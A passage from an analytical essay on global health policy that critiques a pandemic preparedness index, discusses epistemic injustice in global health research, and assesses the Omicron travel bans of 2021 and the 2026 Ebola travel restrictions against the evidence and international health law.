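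Analysts scored each country on 140 questions, using only public information. They grouped the answers into 34 indicators and then into six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the country's wider risks. The total was a weighted average of the category scores, and an international panel of experts advised on the weights. Relying on public documents favours governments that publish many plans, whether or not they can carry them out.

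The index's rankings depended as much on how it weighted its indicators as on how countries scored. The United States scored about 25 out of 100 on access to health care and ranked 175th in the world. But access was one of about six indicators in one of six categories, so if all of them had counted equally, it would have made up a thirty-sixth of the total. Perfect access would then have raised the American score by about two points (75 ÷ 36), and no access at all would have lowered it by less than one (25 ÷ 36). Since the United States led by 5.6 points, it would have ranked first either way. Someone who thinks the main problem in an epidemic is that sick people cannot afford a doctor would have chosen different weights. Early in 2020 Ahmad Razavi, Ngozi Erondu and Ebere Okereke criticised the index for favouring the priorities of high-income countries.

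COVID-19 then killed more than a million Americans. Najmul Haider and colleagues found in 2020 that countries' scores did not correlate with how fast they detected the virus or how many people died. Enoch Abbey and colleagues compared members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that the overall score did not predict how well they responded. A larger 2022 study in *The Lancet*, which covered 177 countries up to September 2021, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates, but found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another.

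Elizabeth Cameron, Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell, who helped develop the index, replied in April 2020 that it measured a country's capacities and could not predict whether its leaders would use them. They also pointed out that it had rated no country fully prepared and had marked the United States down for poor access to care and low public confidence in government. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the ranking hard to test, because one can always attribute a bad outcome to bad leadership.

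The other reply was statistical, since poor countries often have young populations and record few of their deaths, which can make them look successful when they are not. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma, with Nuzzo, Bell and others, compared the scores with estimates of excess deaths that accounted for both age and undercounting. Countries with higher scores had fewer deaths by this measure, although the United States remained an outlier. This weakens the popular claim that poor countries proved the index wrong by outperforming rich ones. It does not fully answer Abbey, who studied rich countries that count deaths relatively well, though Abbey's data covered only the first months of the pandemic.

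An indicator can be poor without being unjust. The high ranking misled Americans too, and they had considerable influence over global health. To show a hermeneutical injustice, critics would need cases in which the index harmed people who were excluded from designing it, for instance because a donor used the scores to fund a laboratory where patients needed a clinic. Comparing scores with COVID-19 deaths does not show whether this happened.

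### Who sets the terms

The choice between laboratories and clinics reflects a broader tension between health security and universal health coverage, the goal that everyone can get care without financial hardship. *Epistemic injustice in global health knowledge creation* (2026) examined 222 English-language journal articles on how the two fit together. Countries in the global North accounted for 33.8% of the institutional affiliations listed but 61.7% of all author affiliations. Authorship became modestly more diverse after 2020.

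These figures exclude work published in French, Spanish or Portuguese. Counting authors is also an imperfect way to find out whose concepts they use. *Where is knowledge from the global South* (Pratt and de Vries, 2023) distinguishes a scholar's location from the tradition in which the scholar thinks. A researcher in Nairobi may adopt a London journal's categories to get published there, and adding her as an author would then change the count without changing the ideas.

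Antimicrobial resistance occurs when microbes evolve to survive the drugs used against them. In *Tracing epistemic injustice in global antimicrobial resistance research*, Cheah, Lewycka and de Vries (2025) note that a recent WHO committee on research priorities in this field acknowledged having too many members from Europe and the Americas. Committee members tend to be prominent researchers, and prominence depends partly on publishing in English. Most research funding goes to basic research and new antibiotics. Prescribing in local clinics, antibiotic use on farms and cheap, fast tests for resistance receive much less attention, although they matter greatly in poorer countries.

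Cheah and colleagues wrote a commentary and did not measure whether a different committee would have chosen differently. WHO's Americas region also includes Haiti and Bolivia, so the committee's imbalance was not simply between rich and poor countries. Poorer countries also need new antibiotics. Their best example is rapid malaria tests, which health agencies introduced to stop clinics from giving malaria drugs to patients who did not need them. Antibiotic prescriptions then rose unexpectedly in Afghanistan, Uganda and Tanzania. People who work in such clinics could have told the planners that a clinician who has ruled out malaria still has a feverish patient to treat.

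Advocates sometimes have to reshape a problem to fit an official category. *On the nature and structure of epistemic injustice* (Bhaumik, 2024) describes how campaigners had to present antivenom as the solution to snakebite to get the condition onto WHO's list of neglected tropical diseases, which favours conditions that a single intervention can control. Bhaumik objects that programmes for these diseases mostly leave out housing, poverty and health systems, although the category itself refers to poverty. The campaigners had to accept someone else's description of the problem, but the compromise may have been worthwhile because the list brought snakebite attention it had lacked.

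### Respect for people and support for their claims

A 2025 preprint, *Decolonising Epistemic Injustice in Global Health*, disputes this whole line of criticism, arguing that people who speak of epistemic injustice in global health tend to confuse moral respect for a person with evidence for that person's claims. A villager may deserve a careful hearing and still be wrong, and a mistaken medical belief can kill. Researchers who give competing claims equal credibility regardless of evidence can license harmful practices. The preprint's cases include umbilical cord care and snakebite treatment.

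In parts of Africa and Asia, some families put ash or animal dung on a newborn's cord stump, which can give the baby tetanus. A nurse who keeps quiet about this out of respect for local knowledge puts the child at risk. People bitten by venomous snakes often go first to a healer, who may cut the wound or apply herbs, and some then reach a hospital too late for antivenom to save them.

The objection fails against Fricker, who already ties credibility to evidence. A nurse who gives little weight to the case for dung does not wrong the family, just as Mbeki's critics did not wrong him. The objection is much stronger against Richardson, who writes in a footnote that he accepts "different ways of parsing phenomena that all vie equally for epistemic status". He wants readers to treat conspiracy theories as valid critiques of power. But a theory can express a justified grievance and still be false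 about the vaccine, and a person who acts on it may die. Giving all perspectives equal status would also protect the colonial doctors' perspective, which Richardson rightly condemns.

Bhakuni and Abimbola could reply that they never claim local knowledge is always right. They write that a local view may be inadequate on its own and that outsiders sometimes see what insiders cannot. They accept that some treatments work everywhere, but argue that health workers need local knowledge to put them into practice. The extra credibility they recommend is for marginalised groups who are credible. Elsewhere in the same article, though, they speak of a need to "defer" to local knowledge, a stronger demand that the preprint can fairly criticise.

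Pratt and de Vries are even less exposed to this criticism, since their account concerns ethics and makes no claims about which treatments work. They ask who produces ethical knowledge, whose theories scholars apply and whose voices researchers seek out. They want to keep ideas from the North and add others so that scholars can debate across traditions. But they also say that anyone who thinks scholars have already found the main global values, and so need no greater epistemic justice, commits a testimonial injustice by saying so, though they concede in the next sentence that such a person might be right. Treating a possibly correct opinion as an injustice to others comes close to the confusion the preprint describes.

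Umbilical cord care shows how far the critique is right. Trials in Nepal, Bangladesh and Pakistan found that cleaning the stump with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic, reduced newborn deaths, while trials in Zambia and Tanzania found no clear benefit. Since 2022 WHO has recommended keeping the cord clean and dry, and using chlorhexidine only where families commonly apply harmful substances such as dung. Whether dung is dangerous does not depend on local belief. But a health ministry cannot follow the recommendation without finding out what families do, and it will learn little from mothers who expect to be scolded.

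Snakebite patients can be right to doubt hospital treatment. When clinics in part of rural Ghana switched to a new antivenom in the 2000s, the share of snakebite patients who died rose from 1.8% to 12.1%, because the product worked poorly against the local viper. According to Bhaumik, when the African Society of Venimology complained that the global snakebite campaign had not properly involved African experts, others dismissed the complaint as an attempt to create controversy.

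The preprint proposes realist standards of evidence together with fair access to the means of inquiry, and the Ghanaian case shows the need for both. Bhaumik reports that from 2007 to 2022, organisations in countries mostly free of neglected tropical diseases received 75% of direct funding for research on them. Some of that money may have paid for work in affected countries, but the recipients had more control over what to study. A West African laboratory with the funds to test each new antivenom against the venom of local snakes could have caught the bad product before clinics used it.

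## The travel bans that followed South Africa's report of Omicron

South Africa and Botswana had laboratories with the money and skill to catch a new danger early. In November 2021 their scientists identified the Omicron variant about two weeks after collecting the earliest samples now known to contain it. They reported it publicly within days, and dozens of governments responded by restricting travel from southern Africa.

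### From the first samples to the announcement

In early November, South Africa was recording only 100 to 200 new COVID-19 cases a day. Around the middle of the month, cases began to rise in Gauteng, the province that contains Johannesburg and Pretoria. Viana, Moyo and colleagues (2022) report in *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* that laboratories doing routine testing noticed that a common PCR test had begun to miss the virus's spike gene while still detecting the other parts of its genetic material that the test looks for. The earlier Alpha variant had caused the same failure, but Alpha was rare in South Africa, so scientists sequenced these samples first.

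By 19 November they had results from eight samples, all of the same unfamiliar virus. They then found it in 29 of 32 routine samples from across Gauteng. In Botswana, less than 360 kilometres away, a laboratory doing weekly surveillance had sequenced four samples from foreign visitors on a diplomatic mission. Its scientists reported the unusual mutations to the health ministry on 22 November and the next day posted the sequences on GISAID, an international database of virus genomes. *Genomic Perspectives on the Emerging SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant* dates the first Omicron genome on GISAID to 22 November. That genome came from a traveller who had flown from South Africa to Hong Kong.

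Tulio de Oliveira, who leads South Africa's network of genomic laboratories, described the next two days to Chotiner (2021) in *How South African Researchers Identified the Omicron Variant of COVID*. On Tuesday 23 November he learned that a private company had sent in six heavily mutated genomes. He phoned the director general of health and wrote to WHO. Officials promised him a meeting with the health minister in 36 hours, so his network had that long to find out whether this was one small chain of infection or something much larger. By Thursday morning it had sequenced about 100 randomly selected samples from across Gauteng, and all of them contained the new variant. De Oliveira briefed President Cyril Ramaphosa at half past ten. The media were already reporting a new variant, and Ramaphosa decided to be open about it. The government held a press briefing at midday.

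WHO dates South Africa's official report to 24 November. On 26 November it classified the virus as a variant of concern and named it Omicron. By then the variant had probably been spreading for weeks. Viana and colleagues estimate that the Omicron genomes from southern Africa shared a common ancestor around 9 October. They caution that the variant may not have originated in Gauteng.

### Which borders closed, and for how long

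The United Kingdom announced a flight suspension on 25 November, the day of the press briefing, and other governments quickly copied it. *Fifteen Days in December* (Schermerhorn, Case and colleagues, 2022) catalogued 221 travel policies that national governments issued in the three weeks from 24 November. On 26 November the European Union recommended that its members restrict travel from Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe. Almost every government that banned flights or entry named the same seven countries. Some added Zambia, Angola and Malawi, and others added Nigeria and Egypt because infected travellers had recently been there.

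By 28 November WHO had counted 56 countries with travel measures against the variant. Japan, Israel and Morocco shut out all foreign visitors. In WHO's African region, by contrast, relatively few of the new policies were entry bans, and more than half applied to travellers from every country.

The bans were slow to end. Only 15% of the restrictions had an expected end date, and governments later extended several of those. In the first three weeks, only Cambodia, Israel, Sri Lanka and the United Kingdom lifted their entry bans entirely and replaced them with screening. Britain's ban ended on 15 December and Canada's on 18 December. The United States kept its ban until 31 December, when its own Omicron cases were rising rapidly.

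### What the governments and WHO said

Governments that closed their borders believed South Africa's report and described the bans as precautions. Tsui, McCrone and colleagues write in *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* (2023) that Britain wanted to slow the variant's spread while it offered more vaccination to people at risk.

South Africa called the bans "draconian" and unscientific, according to the Daily Monitor. The next day, in *South Africa's response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (DIRCO, 2021), the foreign ministry compared the bans to punishing the country for its advanced sequencing. Naledi Pandor, the foreign minister, said she respected every country's right to take precautions, but that the bans were harming families, tourism and business.

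The ministry also gave an assurance that no infected person could leave South Africa, which was plainly wrong. On 26 November, Dutch officials tested 624 people arriving in Amsterdam from South Africa, and 61 had COVID-19. RIVM (2021), the Dutch public health institute, at first found Omicron in 14 of the 61 and later raised the figure to 18, or about 3% of everyone tested. These passengers had several strains of Omicron, so they had very probably caught it separately. Other countries therefore had good reason to expect that flights from South Africa would bring in more cases.

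WHO opposed the bans. Its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said on 29 November that the current system discouraged countries from alerting others to threats (Global Issues, *Omicron COVID variant underlines need for global 'pandemic treaty'*, 2021). In its travel advice the next day, WHO (2021) said that blanket bans would not prevent international spread and would place "a heavy burden on lives and livelihoods", but it accepted that testing and quarantine might delay the variant or reduce the number of cases crossing borders. WHO therefore disagreed with the banning governments about means as much as aims. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2021), quoted the advice on 8 December in calling for an immediate end to the bans, which were also costing its members money.

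At its January 2022 meeting, the IHR Emergency Committee praised South Africa for identifying the variant and sharing the information quickly, according to Tourism Update's *WHO recommends easing/lifting of COVID-19 travel restrictions*, and repeated its concern about blanket bans. Philippine News Agency's *WHO says Covid-19 pandemic still 'an extraordinary event'* quotes WHO's conclusion that the failure to limit Omicron's spread demonstrated "the ineffectiveness of such measures over time". That failure is evidence against using bans to keep Omicron out, but not against using them to gain an extra week or two.

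### Whether the bans met the conditions of Article 43

Article 43 requires a scientific basis for additional measures, and governments had some on 26 November. Omicron had more than 30 mutations in its spike protein, and scientists expected some of them to help it evade antibodies. The share of positive COVID-19 tests in Gauteng had risen from below 1% to 16% in three weeks. Nobody yet knew how severe the illness was. Since Article 43 does not require conclusive evidence, these facts would have justified a brief emergency measure against South Africa.

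The evidence for bans on the whole region was weaker. Tsui and colleagues note that when Britain announced restrictions on 11 southern African countries, only four countries in the world had posted an Omicron sequence. At least seven of the 11 had therefore posted none. Officials could reasonably guess that the variant had reached Lesotho, which South Africa surrounds, but they had less reason to assume it had reached Angola. Schermerhorn and colleagues found that most restrictions had no link to data on a country's cases or on how well it monitored the virus.

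The bans look hardest to defend when compared with less restrictive alternatives, such as quarantine. Most let citizens and residents come home if they took tests and went into quarantine. These governments therefore accepted that quarantine reduced the risk enough, and a South African visitor in quarantine is no more infectious than a Briton returning from South Africa. A government could reply that it had to admit its own citizens and had too few quarantine rooms for anyone else. It could add that tests before departure would not have been enough. *SARS-CoV-2 Testing of Aircraft Wastewater* reports that pre-boarding tests and vaccination passes did not prevent "massive importation" of Omicron into Europe. This reply is persuasive for the first few days, but less so for a ban that lasted a month, because a government can find more rooms or limit arrivals to the number it can house.

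Governments could easily meet the duty to review their measures within three months, and Britain, Canada and the United States all lifted their bans well before then. But few governments had said in advance what evidence would lead them to lift a ban.

In *Travel restrictions and variants of concern* (Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2022), sixteen specialists in global health law accepted that a travel restriction can be lawful when it follows the evolving evidence and no milder measure is feasible. They objected that governments had imposed the Omicron bans without considering WHO's guidance and had targeted southern Africa despite evidence that the variant had spread well beyond it. The first objection needs some qualification, because WHO published its advice on Omicron only after 56 countries had acted, although its general guidance already favoured risk-based measures. The second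 objection is strong against any ban that continued into mid-December. *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern* calls the conditions of Article 43 "somewhat malleable" in practice, since evidence during the pandemic was limited and changed quickly.

### What the bans cost

The best figures on the cost of the bans come from South African tourism. Britain had barred travel from the country for 291 days over the earlier Beta variant, and lifted that ban less than seven weeks before it announced the new one. A day after the new British ban, the Federated Hospitality Association of Southern Africa and the Southern Africa Tourism Services Association surveyed their members. The 603 businesses that replied had lost an average of 2,506 bookings each for the next four months, or about 1.5 million in total. The 390 businesses that estimated their lost revenue reported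 a combined loss of 940 million rand (about £43 million).

These numbers are rough. Businesses that had lost the most were probably the most likely to reply, and a hotel and a tour operator may both have counted the same guest. Some tourists would also have cancelled because they feared the variant, even if the borders had stayed open. On the other hand, the survey covered only the first two days, and tourism was worth about 82 billion rand a year to South Africa.

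The bans also stranded travellers. Several countries did not let passengers from southern Africa change planes at their airports. Many routes out of the region run through Johannesburg and then Europe or the Gulf, so people whose own governments would have let them in sometimes could not get home. Morocco allowed tourists to leave but suspended all incoming flights, so there were no planes to take them.

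Schermerhorn and colleagues report that the flight suspensions also made Omicron harder to study, because they delayed shipments of laboratory reagents to southern Africa. They don't say how long the delays were or which studies they affected. Any delay was awkward for governments such as Britain's, which had suspended flights and was also asking for better evidence about the variant's severity.

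### What the bans achieved

A ban can delay an epidemic only by reducing the number of infections that start it. While infections are growing exponentially, an epidemic that starts with half as many infections reaches any given size one doubling time later. If a ban blocks a share *q* of the starting infections, and infections double every *D* days, the delay is *D* × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *q*)) days.

| Share of starting infections blocked | Delay if infections double every 2 days | Delay if infections double every 3 days |
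|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 days | 3 days |
| 75% | 4 days | 6 days |
| 90% | 7 days | 10 days |
| 99% | 13 days | 20 days |

The starting infections include those already in the country, which no ban can block. Early arrivals also lead to far more infections than late ones. If infections double every two days, a person who arrives ten days before a ban has led to about 32 infections by the time the ban begins. To delay an outbreak by two weeks, a government would therefore have to act almost before anyone knows that the variant exists.

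Tsui and colleagues analysed 115,622 Omicron genomes and traced at least 6,455 separate introductions of the virus into England. Most led to no detectable further spread. The eight largest chains of transmission accounted for more than 60% of the English genomes in the study, and six of those had probably begun before Britain's travel restrictions started on 26 November. To block 90% of the initial infections, the ban would have had to keep out nine infections for every one that was already spreading or got in anyway.

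In the same study, about 80% of the Omicron infections reported in England by the end of January came from 399 introductions that led to local spread. The researchers counted introductions up to 15 December, when the restrictions ended. Only 29 of the 399 came before the restrictions began, and the other 370 came while they were in force. Most of the earliest cases had come from South Africa, but by early December a growing number were coming from other countries with Omicron outbreaks and many flights to England. The researchers did not design the study to measure how many infections the ban prevented, so it cannot rule out that the ban delayed Omicron's spread by a few days.

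McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of Canada's bans in *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions*. They used the relationship between cases abroad and introductions into Canada just before each ban to predict how many introductions would have followed without it, then simulated the outbreaks that the prevented introductions would have caused. By their estimate, the Omicron ban kept out 1,681 travellers and prevented about 10 introductions and 664 diagnosed cases, less than 0.1% of the total. The United States was the source of 72% of the introductions that led to further spread of BA.1, the original form of Omicron, and 90% for BA.1.1, a close relative. The American share may be too high, because American samples made up a large part of the foreign genomes in the study. But even if the ban had prevented ten times as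 many cases, they would have been under 1% of the total.

*Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions* (Gangavarapu, Abdo and colleagues, 2025) examined countries that sequenced many samples and received many passengers from the places where each variant was first found. Omicron had arrived in these countries a median of 10 days before their restrictions began.

The best evidence for travel bans comes from other variants. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that Canada's suspension of flights from India in April 2021 may have prevented about 700,000 diagnosed cases of Delta, more than Canada actually had. They estimate that a 17-day ban on flights from Britain may have prevented about 265,000 cases of Alpha and delayed its peak by 34 days. They describe these figures as upper bounds if their assumptions fail, for instance if the introductions the bans prevented would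 have died out more often than the observed ones. Both bans began when cases were rising fast in one country and the variant was still scarce in Canada. *Should international borders re-open?* found that Australia's much broader travel bans reduced imported infections by about 88% in the first half of 2020.

On 25 November 2021, a minister had a good argument for closing the border quickly and then reviewing the decision. The minister did not know whether Omicron would behave as Delta had in April, or whether it was much deadlier than Delta. If it was much deadlier, even a short delay in its spread could have saved many lives. In three days, a health service giving 500,000 booster doses a day can give another 1.5 million. A government can also lift a ban after a week, but it cannot remove a variant once it has spread.

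The case for suspending flights weakened as evidence arrived. England confirmed its first Omicron case on 27 November, and by 16 December scientists had detected the variant in 87 countries. Experience with earlier variants should also have made governments doubtful. *Regional importation and asymmetric within-country spread of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern* (Han, Kozanli and colleagues, 2022) found that Alpha, Beta, Gamma and Delta had all reached the Netherlands before it restricted flights from the countries where they emerged, and that they kept arriving during the restrictions, mainly from other European countries. Suspending flights was at first a reasonable gamble with a small chance of success, but by the second week of December there was little left to gain from it.

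### Why the Netherlands met no comparable bans

On 30 November the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, announced that it had found Omicron in two samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report to WHO. *Dutch say Omicron variant was already circulating* (Manila Bulletin, 2021) reports that one of the two people had not travelled, which suggested that the variant was already spreading locally. Belgium and Germany also had cases from before South Africa's report, according to the South China Morning Post. Yet other countries did not cut off the Netherlands as they had cut off southern Africa. The Dutch government had itself banned flights from southern Africa on 26 November, a week after the first of the two samples was taken.

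On 27 November, before the Dutch announcement, South Africa's foreign ministry complained of unequal treatment. It said that cases detected in other countries had no recent links with southern Africa, but that the reaction to those countries was "starkly different". Belgium's first patient, who had returned from Egypt through Turkey, had no such links, but the traveller in Hong Kong did.

The order of events explains part of the difference. Dutch health workers took the samples before South Africa's report, but RIVM confirmed Omicron in them only on 29 November, so the governments that closed their borders in the first few days could not have known about the finding. The Dutch samples are evidence against keeping the bans after the end of November, or against still applying them only to southern Africa.

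Known prevalence explains more. In the week beginning 28 November, 35% of COVID-19 tests in Gauteng were positive, and by then Omicron was causing most infections in South Africa. By its update of 7 December 2021, RIVM had confirmed 18 cases in the Netherlands besides the airline passengers, 14 of them in people it had tested after they arrived from southern Africa. Neither routine surveillance nor tests of sewage from across the country had found the variant. Only three Dutch laboratories routinely used the PCR test that could indicate Omicron, so some cases surely went unnoticed. But the sewage results did not depend on who took a test, and they suggest that the variant was still rare. A passenger from Johannesburg was much more likely to be carrying Omicron than one from Amsterdam.

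This explanation works less well for South Africa's neighbours. Several of the countries under bans had reported no Omicron cases, while the Netherlands had confirmed cases and faced no ban. Officials may have assumed, perhaps correctly, that countries with little sequencing had undetected cases. If they did assume this, they were using a lack of evidence as a reason to restrict those countries.

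Open borders also protected the Netherlands from travel bans. It belongs to Europe's Schengen area, where people can usually cross borders without passport checks, so a neighbour that stopped flights from Amsterdam would still have received Dutch visitors by road and rail. Open borders also limited what European countries could gain from banning flights from South Africa, because the variant could still spread from one to another.

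Governments have imposed travel bans on rich countries as well as African ones. After Britain reported Alpha in December 2020, Canada and the Netherlands both stopped flights from there. At almost the same time, Canada responded more mildly to the Beta variant, ordering extra screening and quarantine for travellers from South Africa. From 18 December 2021, France barred most travellers from Britain because of Omicron.

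The clearest inequality in Canada's response to Omicron was that it banned travel from southern Africa but imposed no similar ban on Americans. Southern Africa accounted for about 3% of the introductions that led to further spread of BA.1 before the ban and about 1% during it, while the United States became by far the largest source. Officials could not have known these percentages at the time, but they did know that closing the American border would disrupt Canada's own economy. The ban on southern Africa did little harm to Canada and mostly hurt people who could not vote in Canadian elections.

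## Ebola travel restrictions on Congo, Uganda and South Sudan in 2026

Governments had better reasons to restrict travel during the 2026 Ebola epidemic than during the spread of Omicron. The disease has killed about half of confirmed patients, it has no approved vaccine or drug, and few countries have had any cases. If the restrictions look unjustified even here, they are stronger evidence for the critics' argument than the Omicron bans are.

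### The course of the epidemic

Bundibugyo virus, one of several viruses that cause Ebola disease, had caused two known outbreaks before 2026. In *Notes from the Field*, Zomahoun, Boyd and colleagues (2026) count 149 suspected cases and 37 deaths in Uganda in 2007, and 56 confirmed cases and 17 deaths in Congo in 2012. On 15 May 2026, both countries declared new outbreaks. Health officials believe the virus had already been spreading for weeks, according to PBS (2026).

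Several obstacles help to explain the delay. The epidemic's first centre was Ituri, where armed conflict and displacement make surveillance difficult. The first clusters identified were among health workers with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea, which are also symptoms of more common diseases. According to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), GeneXpert, an automated testing platform, cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, so a clinic that suspected Ebola and used it would have got a negative result. An honest government could lose weeks to these obstacles, so the late declaration is not evidence that Congo hid the outbreak.

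WHO's Director-General declared a PHEIC on 17 May. Health Policy Watch notes that no Director-General had ever done so before convening the Emergency Committee. The epidemic in Congo then grew more than thirtyfold in six months, by the counts of Zomahoun and colleagues for June and of WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) and its earlier updates for September and November:

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in Congo | Deaths |
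|---|---|---|
| 2 June | 363 | 62 |
| 7 September | 6,757 | 3,267 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

The outbreak is now the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. At the same stage, the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016 had caused two-thirds as many cases, according to Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress* (2026). Violence is a major reason for its size. By mid-November, WHO had verified 81 attacks on health care. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) describes one on 5 November that killed 66 civilians in North Kivu and disrupted monitoring of more than 1,000 people who had been in contact with patients.

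Uganda had a very different outbreak. It confirmed two cases on 15 May, both in people infected in Congo. In total it confirmed 20 cases, and two of those patients died. Most of the other patients had also travelled from Congo, though some health workers caught the virus in Uganda. Officials followed 836 contacts until the danger had passed.

Sources disagree about when Uganda's outbreak ended because they count from different events. The health ministry declared it over on 28 July, 42 days after the last locally infected patient left hospital, according to allAfrica's *Uganda is Ebola-Free* (2026). The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, said there had been no new confirmed case since 21 June. But one imported patient remained in care until 16 July, according to WHO Africa's *Uganda begins countdown to end of Ebola outbreak*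 (2026). WHO declared the outbreak over 42 days after that patient's discharge, on 27 August. WHO's date is the best one for judging the travel restrictions, because its count began only when no known patient remained.

In October a traveller who had flown from Uganda without symptoms tested positive in Nigeria. Kenya also had cases that autumn. Nigeria and Kenya contained the virus, and in early December Africa CDC expected them to declare their outbreaks over within weeks.

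### Who restricted whom

The United States acted first among distant countries, a day after WHO declared the emergency. By 28 May, 15 countries had imposed some form of travel restriction, according to Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC. CTV News published a Reuters list of the early measures. The main ones, with some that came later, were:

| Date in 2026 | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May | United States | Bars foreign nationals who were in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the past 21 days |
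| 19 May | Jordan | Bars travellers arriving from Congo and Uganda |
| 19 May | Bahrain | Bars foreign travellers from all three countries for 30 days |
| 22 May | United States | Extends its ban to permanent residents |
| 27 May | Canada | Bars residents of all three countries for 90 days |
| 27 May | Thailand | Requires 21 days of quarantine after travel from Congo or Uganda |
| 13 July | United States | Bars its own citizens in Congo from commercial flights home until they have spent 21 days in a third country |
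| 30 October | Saudi Arabia | Bars people who were in Kenya, or any country with an active outbreak, in the past 21 days |
| 3 November | United States | Requires every passenger flying there to attest to not having been in Congo in the past 21 days |

In its *Order* (2026), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention justified the first American ban by citing the "serious risk" of bringing Ebola into the country. Saudi Arabia, according to Riyadh Daily, cited assessments by its own health authorities. It also stopped its citizens from travelling to Kenya and stopped issuing visas to people arriving from there. Kuwait, Madagascar and El Salvador announced similar measures against Kenya, according to *Saudi Arabia invokes travel restrictions for Kenya* (Thome, 2026).

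African governments restricted travel too. Rwanda shut its border with eastern Congo within days of the declaration. Al Jazeera reported in May that Uganda had suspended direct flights to and from Congo and stopped buses and boats for four weeks, though it let freight and food through, and that Congo itself had halted flights to Bunia. Kaseya's description of the restrictions as something Western countries were doing to Africa was therefore incomplete. But Congo's neighbours face a much greater risk than the United States, because thousands of people cross their land borders to trade or visit relatives.

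The European Union's Health Security Committee decided on 22 May that even screening arriving passengers was unnecessary. On 9 June the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the president of the European Commission to press for tighter measures. Lee (2026) reports in *US urges Europe to step up travel measures* that the administration hinted it might otherwise restrict travel from Europe, including for the football World Cup. A Commission spokesperson replied that there was no evidence that more border measures were needed. European governments thus faced possible US travel restrictions for following WHO's advice.

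The bans also affected routes between countries that had not restricted each other. On 29 May the Dutch airline KLM cancelled its flights between Amsterdam and Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, because some countries would not admit people who had recently passed through the airport, including KLM's crews.

### The objections of WHO and Africa CDC

WHO told governments on 17 May not to close borders or restrict travel or trade, saying such measures "have no basis in science". PAHO (2026), WHO's office for the Americas, circulated the advice. WHO was more measured in its formal recommendations of 22 May. It advised against suspending flights or refusing entry "at the time" and rated the risk to countries not bordering the outbreak as low. It asked Congo and Uganda to question departing travellers, take their temperatures and stop patients' contacts from travelling abroad.

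The claim that the restrictions have "no basis in science" is too strong. A person can carry the virus for up to 21 days before falling ill, so temperature checks will miss some infected travellers, as the case in Nigeria shows. WHO argued more convincingly that closures push people towards informal crossings where nobody checks them. This is a serious objection to closing a land border such as Rwanda's, but it hardly applies to flights across the Atlantic.

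A rough calculation suggests that the risk from each traveller was small. In November Congo was reporting up to 500 new cases a week. At that rate, at most about 1,500 people who would later become confirmed cases could have been incubating the virus at one time, or about one in 73,000 of Congo's roughly 110 million people. If there were three times as many infections, it was one in 24,000. By comparison, about one in 35 of the passengers from South Africa tested in Amsterdam in November 2021 had Omicron.

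Risk varies widely around the average, since Ituri and North Kivu account for more than 90% of recent cases. A nurse returning from Beni poses a much greater risk than a student from Kinshasa. A government may also reasonably take more precautions against an infection that kills half its patients. But Ebola spreads through body fluids, and patients are most infectious late in the illness, so a hospital that recognises a case early has a good chance of containing it.

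Africa CDC objected most strongly to the treatment of Uganda and South Sudan. On 21 July it asked the United States to remove Uganda from the ban, and said that countries that detect outbreaks early and report them openly deserve recognition and support. Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda* (2026) also reports that Africa CDC proposed alternatives, including health declarations and monitoring travellers according to their exposure. The agency acknowledged that continued transmission in Congo called for vigilance.

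### Whether the restrictions followed the risk

The restrictions on Congo reflected a real risk. The country had hundreds of suspected Ebola cases in May and thousands of confirmed cases by September, and the virus was still spreading in December. Congo would probably have faced restrictions however promptly it had reported, so they were not a response to its openness. It is less clear that they were the mildest adequate measure, as Article 43 requires. Thailand's quarantine covered the whole incubation period without turning healthy travellers away, though it would be expensive for a country with many arrivals.

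The first American ban exempted the country's own citizens, a weakness it shared with many of the Omicron bans. The rules of July and November removed that exemption. According to *New Ebola travel rule kicks in for all passengers heading to US* (James, 2026), the November rule names only Congo and applies to both citizens and foreigners. It expires on 18 December unless the government changes it. This rule fits the risk much better than the ban of 18 May, which treated three very different countries the same way.

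In May there was also some reason to restrict travel from Uganda. It had only two confirmed cases, but WHO rated the risk there as high, and by 2 June it had 15. That justified a short restriction while officials found out whether the virus was spreading locally, but not the later renewals. The United States renewed its ban on 11 September and again on 11 October, for 30 days each, although WHO had declared Uganda's outbreak over in August. On 28 September Canada extended its measures for 60 days. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Government of Canada extends temporary border measures* (2026) cited an "evolving risk" in neighbouring countries, including Uganda and South Sudan.

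Officials could defend these extensions by pointing out that people from Congo pass through Uganda and might hide where they had been. The Nigerian case in October made this worry more credible. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports that Uganda responded by barring travellers who had been in Congo from transiting. This dealt with the risk without shutting out Ugandans. The same worry applied to Rwanda, which borders North Kivu, but the American ban did not include it. By September, the restrictions on Uganda reflected neither its number of cases nor its government's record of reporting them.

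South Sudan had even more reason to complain, because it had not recorded even a suspected case when Kaseya spoke on 28 May, ten days after the American ban began (remarks reported in Cullinan (2026), *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises*). CDC's own justification for the ban described the virus as confirmed only in Congo and Uganda. But the Carrier Liaison Program's bulletin to airlines, *Prevention and Screening of Individuals with Travel Nexus* (2026), falsely referred to "outbreaks of Ebola" in all three countries.

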